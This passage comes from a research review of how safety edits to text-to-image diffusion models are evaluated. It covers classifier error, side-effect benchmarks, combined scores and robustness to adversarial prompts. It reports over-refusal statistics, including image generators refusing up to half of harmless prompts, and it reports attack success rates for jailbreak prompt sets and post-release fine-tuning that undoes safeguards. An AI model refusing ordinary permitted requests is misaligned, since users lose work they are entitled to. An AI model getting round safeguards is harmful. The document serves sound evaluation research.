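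CLIPScore misses other kinds of damage, such as the wrong counts, colours and positions that Yousaf and colleagues found. Published scores can also contain misprints. Park and colleagues list a CLIPScore of 19.88 for DUO at a $\beta$ of 500, compared with 30.95 for the original model and 30.84 at a $\beta$ of 250. The 19.88 is almost certainly an error, because the middle setting of 500 is very unlikely to have done so much more harm than the stronger setting of 250.

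Testing only on COCO captions would miss much of the damage, even with a perfect metric, because these captions describe everyday scenes far from most unsafe concepts. Suppose 2% of the captions involve something close to the erased concept, such as swimmers or injuries. If CLIPScore fell by 10 points on those and stayed the same on the rest, the average would fall by only 0.2 points.

### How unsafe-image classifiers err

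The classifiers behind IP, usually NudeNet and Q16, flagged 6% of the images that Stable Diffusion generated for Liu and colleagues' harmless COCO captions. If a classifier catches a share $h$ of unsafe images and wrongly flags a share $f$ of safe ones, and the true unsafe share is $p$, then

$$\text{IP} = hp + f(1-p), \qquad p = \frac{\text{IP} - f}{h - f}$$

If $f$ is 0.06 and, for illustration, $h$ is 0.80, an IP of 0.51 corresponds to a true unsafe share of 61%. An IP of 0.07 corresponds to 1.4% and an IP of 0.08 to 2.7%, so near the bottom of the scale a difference of 0.01 can double the true share. Because the false-positive rate also varies with the images, small differences between low IP scores mean little. AlignGuard's rank-8 adapter, for example, had an IP of 0.03, which would be impossible if the classifiers wrongly flagged 6% of its safe outputs.

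In *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) checked classifiers against human labels. Three experts labelled each of 8,015 images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 for nudity, violence and horror, and the study used the majority label. Only 41% of the images generated from I2P's unsafe prompts were judged unsafe. For a set of prompts from 4chan, the figure was 23%, even though an automatic service had rated every prompt as highly toxic. Many of the 4chan prompts expressed opinions or gave the model little to draw. A low share of unsafe images can therefore result from weak prompts, so it is informative only when compared with the original model's share on the same prompts.

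The classifiers also disagreed with the experts in different ways. NudeNet detects only exposed body parts, so it misses violence and horror. MHSC, a classifier trained on several kinds of unsafe image, was conservative, while a model that answers questions about pictures was more sensitive. Chen and colleagues chose the question-answering model for its accuracy and flexibility. Disagreement often came from abstract or artistic pictures and poor image quality.

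The choice of classifier and set-up can completely change how strong a method appears. ESD-u is a good example because four teams have tested it on I2P prompts.

| Tested by | What the team counted | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Gandikota and colleagues | Exposed body parts, after erasing nudity | 83% |
| Ruan and colleagues | Images flagged in any category | 40% |
| Liu and colleagues | Images flagged in any category, after erasing seven category names | 31% |
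| Chen and colleagues | Images with nudity, violence or horror, after erasing 14 keywords | 6% |

Chen and colleagues attribute the weak result to settings that need adjusting for each concept. They used the settings from each method's original paper, which may not suit a list that mixes "nudity", "corpse" and "distorted face". Their result is relevant to a developer who wants to suppress many concepts at once, but it is weak evidence of how well ESD-u removes nudity alone.

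If a metric counts all exposed body parts, a model can score well by hiding feet and bellies. Chen and colleagues subtract the percentage reduction in other exposed body parts from the percentage reduction in exposed genitals, so a positive difference means that suppression concentrates on genitals. The difference was 12.0 points for SLD's medium setting and 10.3 for ESD-x, but −0.3 for ESD-u. It was lowest, at −6.4, for SalUn, which finds and retrains the weights most involved in unsafe images, meaning that SalUn removed other body parts more thoroughly than genitals.

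### AlignGuard's safe prompts, tested again

Liu and colleagues write that AlignGuard keeps generative capabilities intact, citing a small rise in FID and a 1.20-point drop in CLIPScore on COCO captions. Ruan and colleagues later tested AlignGuard on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with safe prompts from Pick-a-Pic, the preference collection HPD, and the test prompt set DrawBench. Unlike ImageReward and PickScore, the aesthetic score measures a picture's appearance without using the prompt. Higher is better for CLIPScore, ImageReward, PickScore, and the aesthetic score.

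| Prompts | Model | ImageReward | PickScore | CLIPScore | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | Original | 0.161 | 20.5 | 27.5 | 5.43 |
| | AlignGuard | −0.106 | 20.1 | 25.9 | 5.47 |
| | T2I-SPO | 0.282 | 20.4 | 27.0 | 5.47 |
| HPD | Original | 0.130 | 20.8 | 29.4 | 5.60 |
| | AlignGuard | −0.080 | 20.3 | 27.6 | 5.63 |
| | T2I-SPO | 0.233 | 20.7 | 28.8 | 5.60 |
| DrawBench | Original | −0.014 | 21.1 | 26.8 | 5.22 |
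| | AlignGuard | −0.168 | 20.9 | 26.0 | 5.28 |
| | T2I-SPO | 0.032 | 21.0 | 26.5 | 5.27 |

AlignGuard's ImageReward fell by 0.27 on Pick-a-Pic, 0.21 on HPD and 0.15 on DrawBench. For comparison, ordinary preference training with Diffusion-DPO raised the same model's ImageReward by 0.22 in Fu and colleagues' experiments, which used different prompts. CLIPScore also fell on all three sets, by 0.8 to 1.8 points, while the aesthetic score rose slightly. These changes suggest that AlignGuard's pictures remained attractive but followed their prompts less closely. A user might not notice this from one picture, and a test of image quality alone would not detect it.

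Ruan and colleagues' comparison needs some caution because they were presenting a rival method, T2I-SPO. It trains partly on Pick-a-Pic pairs and uses PickScore to label them, which favours it on the first set of prompts and on PickScore. They also used a single random seed. But T2I-SPO's advantages don't explain why AlignGuard did worse than the unmodified model, and the drop in CLIPScore agrees with the one Liu and colleagues themselves reported. AlignGuard probably preserves most of the model's abilities, but it is too strong to call them "intact".

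The same caution applies to the claim that T2I-SPO matches or exceeds the original model. T2I-SPO's ImageReward was higher than the original's on all three sets, but its CLIPScore was 0.3 to 0.6 points lower on each. RECE's ImageReward scores of 0.071, 0.104 and −0.127 were between those of AlignGuard and the original model.

### Requests close to the unsafe concept

A better test of retention uses harmless things that look like the unsafe concept. After removing violence, Park and colleagues prompted the edited models for ketchup, tomato sauce and strawberry jam, which all resemble blood. They compared 128 images from each edited model with the original model's images using LPIPS, where lower means less change. UCE averaged 0.51 for ketchup, 0.38 for tomato sauce and 0.42 for strawberry jam. Other methods' scores on these foods include 0.18 and 0.28 for two settings of DUO, 0.58 for ESD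 and 0.11 for SPM.

DUO therefore did much less damage than UCE or ESD, which supports the idea that training on pairs protects look-alikes. SPM's low value is less impressive because Park and his co-authors found SPM easy to bypass with adversarial prompts, and a method that changes the model little will also preserve a lot. LPIPS measures how much a picture changed but not whether it still shows the same thing, so a score of 0.28 could mean a different bottle of ketchup or a bottle of something else.

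In the same experiment, removing nudity with UCE changed images of women by an LPIPS of 0.42 and images of men by 0.31. Gandikota and colleagues had found an LPIPS of 0.12 on COCO captions after a similar edit. The two teams may have used different settings, but such a gap would be expected if damage concentrates near the erased concept.

Nude art is harder to test because the correct output depends on which concepts the developer lists as unsafe. NudeNet would flag a faithful picture in the manner of *Sleeping Venus*, while PickScore would probably give it a high score. An evaluator has to decide which policy applies before scoring such requests, and averaging results from developers with different policies would be meaningless.

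### Benchmarks of side effects

Two benchmarks from 2025 test neighbouring concepts systematically. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) built 5,056 prompts by adding sizes, colours and materials to 79 everyday objects, such as "a small red wooden car". They erased objects or groups of objects from Stable Diffusion, generated four images per prompt, and used four vision models to check what the images showed. The table gives the results for Stable Diffusion 1.4 with CLIP as the checker. The other three checkers gave similar values.

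| Method | Erased objects still recognised | Other objects still recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.7% | 92.2% |
| UCE | 30.0% | 66.9% |
| RECE | 23.1% | 57.6% |
| MACE | 28.7% | 55.5% |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7% | 54.9% |
| ESD | 32.8% | 53.9% |
| SPM | 34.4% | 53.3% |

UCE lost the least accuracy on objects the model should have kept, but the loss was still about a quarter. SPM and ESD lost the most and also erased the least, so thorough erasure doesn't explain their losses. MACE lost over a third, although it had the best FID in the comparison by Kusumba and colleagues. The two experiments erased different things, but the discrepancy is still a reason not to rely on FID alone.

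Accuracy was lowest for concepts closest to the erased one. For example, erasing "red car" made models worse at drawing red buses. Even after a method erased a broad group such as "vehicle", specific members such as cars still appeared in more than 80% of cases. Saha and colleagues also found that models more often applied colours and materials to the wrong object after erasure. For instance, a model that could no longer draw couches might make the plant blue when asked for a blue couch and a potted plant.

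Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, tested over 100 concepts on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with at least 10 prompts per concept and 10 images per prompt. They chose each concept to be kept by its relationship to the erased one. For instance, they asked for tigers after erasing "cat" and for the moon after erasing "sun". The table gives the share of images in which CLIP recognised the concept to be kept.

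| Method | Similar-looking objects | Artists with similar styles | Paired concepts, such as sun and moon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85.0% | 69.0% | 88.5% |
| UCE | 82.7% | 61.0% | 86.1% |
| MACE | 66.4% | 49.2% | 70.7% |
| ESD | 65.9% | 40.3% | 70.6% |
| Receler | 65.4% | 22.8% | 57.5% |
| AdvUnlearn | 64.3% | 27.4% | 64.6% |

UCE again preserved the most, but CLIP still recognised the erased object in 41.8% of its images in the first category, compared with about 8% for Receler and 9% for AdvUnlearn. Receler and AdvUnlearn, which train against adversarial prompts, each lost more than half of their accuracy on similar artists. Receler also did badly on close relatives within a group, such as other fish after erasing goldfish, where accuracy fell from 92.1% to 36.7%.

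CLIP can identify the main object but gives little information about the rest of the picture, so Amara and colleagues added a question-based test. A language model turns a prompt into questions, such as whether the picture shows a tiger and whether the sky is blue, and a vision-language model answers them. The score is the share of correct answers, and the individual answers show which parts of the prompt the image generator failed to depict.

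*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) describes a smaller test that targeted each of 13 concepts in turn, with the other 12 as controls. The methods that interfered most with unrelated concepts were STEREO and gradient ascent, which raises the denoising error on the unwanted concept. Both findings agree with other work. Kumari and colleagues had earlier failed with gradient ascent, and STEREO had a very poor CMMD in Chatthee and colleagues' comparison.

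These benchmarks mostly test everyday objects and artists. Saha and colleagues leave out people altogether, although images of people are the most likely to be harmed by nudity suppression. Amara and colleagues include some explicit concepts, but their main table for those concepts combines erasure and retention into one number. Neither benchmark covers AlignGuard or DUO, so the rankings don't show how preference training would perform.

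### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal is when a system refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured it in image generators with 4,600 harmless prompts in nine categories. For most categories, a language model converted harmless questions that chatbots tend to refuse into image requests. A second pass removed prompts that had become harmful, and human checks found that over 92% of the remaining prompts in each category were harmless. The researchers then selected prompts that another model, Chameleon-7B, often refused. They also made 1,785 harmful versions.

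The study tested five systems on 1,800 of the harmless prompts and on the harmful set. A response to a harmful prompt counts as safe if the system refuses or produces a harmless image.

| System | Harmless prompts refused | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3, ChatGPT version | 51.7% | 82.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 62.2% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| DALL-E 3, developer version | 18.5% | 67.4% |
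| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with a safety checker | 2.0% | 19.5% |

Safer systems generally refused more harmless requests, with a rank correlation of 0.898 across categories and systems. However, the developer version of DALL-E 3 was safer than both FLUX1.1 Pro and Imagen 3 and refused fewer harmless prompts than either. FLUX1.1 Pro refused 86.5% of harmless prompts in the violence category, well above its average across categories.

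OVERT can't measure the capability lost through safety fine-tuning, because it counts a refusal only when the system returns no image or a completely masked one. Cheng and colleagues left fine-tuned models out. A model like AlignGuard almost always returns an image, so its refusal rate would be near zero even if it returned a picture of friends shaking hands for every boxing match prompt. The prompts would still be useful if an evaluator checked whether each image showed what the user asked for.

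In an OVERT experiment, a language model rewrote harmless prompts to avoid refusals. In the category of illegal activities, the rewriting cut the refusal rate of the ChatGPT version of DALL-E 3 from 74% to 3%, but only 44% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning. The refusal rate alone therefore overstates how well rewriting solved the problem.

### Combining safety and quality in one score

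Ruan and colleagues propose the Unified Alignment Score, or UAScore, to judge both aims at once on unsafe prompts. With the sigmoid function $\sigma$, an average PickScore of $PS$ and an average safety cost of $SC$, their formula is equivalent to

$$\text{UAScore} = \tfrac12\,\sigma(PS - 19.31) + \tfrac12\,\sigma(-2.62 - SC)$$

The two constants are the averages for a model without safety training, so a model with those values would score 0.5. On I2P's sexual prompts, AlignGuard had a PickScore of 18.82 and a safety cost of −5.08. Its quality term is $\sigma(-0.49) = 0.380$ and its safety term is $\sigma(2.46) = 0.921$, which average to 0.651.

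The safety half of the score comes from the researchers' own cost model. They argue that the model is fair to every method because it doesn't depend on any particular one, but T2I-SPO is the only method in the comparison that was trained to improve both halves.

On the full I2P set, the formula also scores the original model (0.696) slightly above AlignGuard (0.690), although classifiers flagged 35.5% of the original model's images and only 13.2% of AlignGuard's. The sigmoid is nearly flat at low costs, so the safety half rises only from 0.831 to 0.971, which is too little to offset AlignGuard's lower PickScore. T2I-SPO scores 0.784, and almost 90% of its lead over AlignGuard comes from the PickScore half, which is ambiguous on unsafe prompts.

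Average costs can also hide a few very harmful images. If 90 images have a cost of −8 and 10 have a cost of 6, the average is −6.6, which is better than the average for 100 harmless images with a cost of −6 each.

Other combined scores have similar problems. Amara and colleagues use the harmonic mean of three percentages: how often the model fails to draw the erased concept, how often it fails to draw synonyms, and how often it succeeds on related concepts. For similar-looking objects, Receler scores 77.6 and UCE 49.3, even though UCE preserved far more of the related concepts. That ranking suits a developer who cares mainly about erasure, but someone choosing a retention term needs the three percentages separately.

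In *DETONATE*, Kaippilly Mana, Borah and colleagues measure how clearly a model's internal activations separate safe inputs from unsafe ones. This score may help explain why a method works, but it can't show whether the model still draws ketchup correctly. They also report CLIPScore and CMMD.

### Results under adversarial prompts

Liu and colleagues tested AlignGuard on four sets of adversarial prompts, using Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table gives the IP.

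| Prompt set | Original model | ESD-u | AlignGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMA | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| SneakyPrompt | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| P4D | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

These are strong results, but all four sets started from CoProV2's test prompts, which resemble AlignGuard's training data. Results also vary greatly between papers, so a method's score under one team's attack may not predict its score under another's. With ESD, 22% of images were still flagged on MMA in this test, compared with 34% in Ruan and colleagues' test and 11% in Kusumba and colleagues' test, which counted only nudity.

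DUO's results vary even more. Park and colleagues reported that it blocked nearly 90% of attempts to produce nudity, and Chatthee and colleagues found that their attack against it succeeded only 1% of the time. Kusumba and colleagues had less success with it. Their table below gives the share of Stable Diffusion 1.4 images in which NudeNet found nudity.

| Method | Ring-A-Bell | MMA | UnlearnDiffAtk |
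|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.5% | 55.2% | 100% |
| UCE | 10.1% | 37.8% | 87.3% |
| ESD | 13.9% | 11.0% | 78.8% |
| DUO | 20.3% | 35.9% | 64.4% |
| EraseFlow | 0.0% | 0.6% | 33.9% |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.2% | 0.0% | 16.9% |

EraseFlow, their own method, trains the model to treat the denoising paths for a safe prompt as the right ones for the unsafe prompt. As with T2I-SPO, the people testing DUO had a competing method to promote, and a different $\beta$ could account for part of the disagreement. But in their tests on harmless captions, DUO nearly matched the original model, with an FID of 18.93 against 18.92 and a CLIPScore of 26.36 against 26.38. They may have used a setting that preserved more and suppressed less.

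DUO also did well in a test of removing fine details, such as the logo on a Nike shoe, without losing the shoe. On a question-answering score that combines removal of the detail with preservation of everything else in the prompt, EraseFlow scored 76.0, DUO 71.3 and ESD 59.4. ESD removed the unwanted detail most reliably of the three, but it also removed too much of the other content.

AdvUnlearn was the most robust single method in the table, partly because it was trained against the same kind of attack used in the last column. It took 24 hours to train, compared with 12 minutes for DUO, and its CLIPScore fell to 24.83. It also preserved related concepts poorly in both side-effect benchmarks. Chen and colleagues also found it highly robust. Under a Ring-A-Bell attack covering nudity, violence and horror, it reduced unsafe images by 94%, compared with 24% for ESD-u and 6% for SPM. Robustness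 and retention need to appear side by side, because attack results alone would make AdvUnlearn look like the obvious choice.

### Fine-tuning after release

Further fine-tuning can restore what safety fine-tuning removed. Adversarial prompts leave the weights unchanged, so a low score on every prompt set above would not rule this out. Liu and colleagues say that merging AlignGuard's adapter into the model makes the safety training hard to reverse, but merging doesn't stop users from training a new adapter.

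A more realistic evaluation than Pan and colleagues' 20-step attack would measure IP after several much longer periods of training, with the compute and data that an ordinary user has. It would also include training on harmless images, because someone who only wants to add a new art style might weaken the safeguard by accident.
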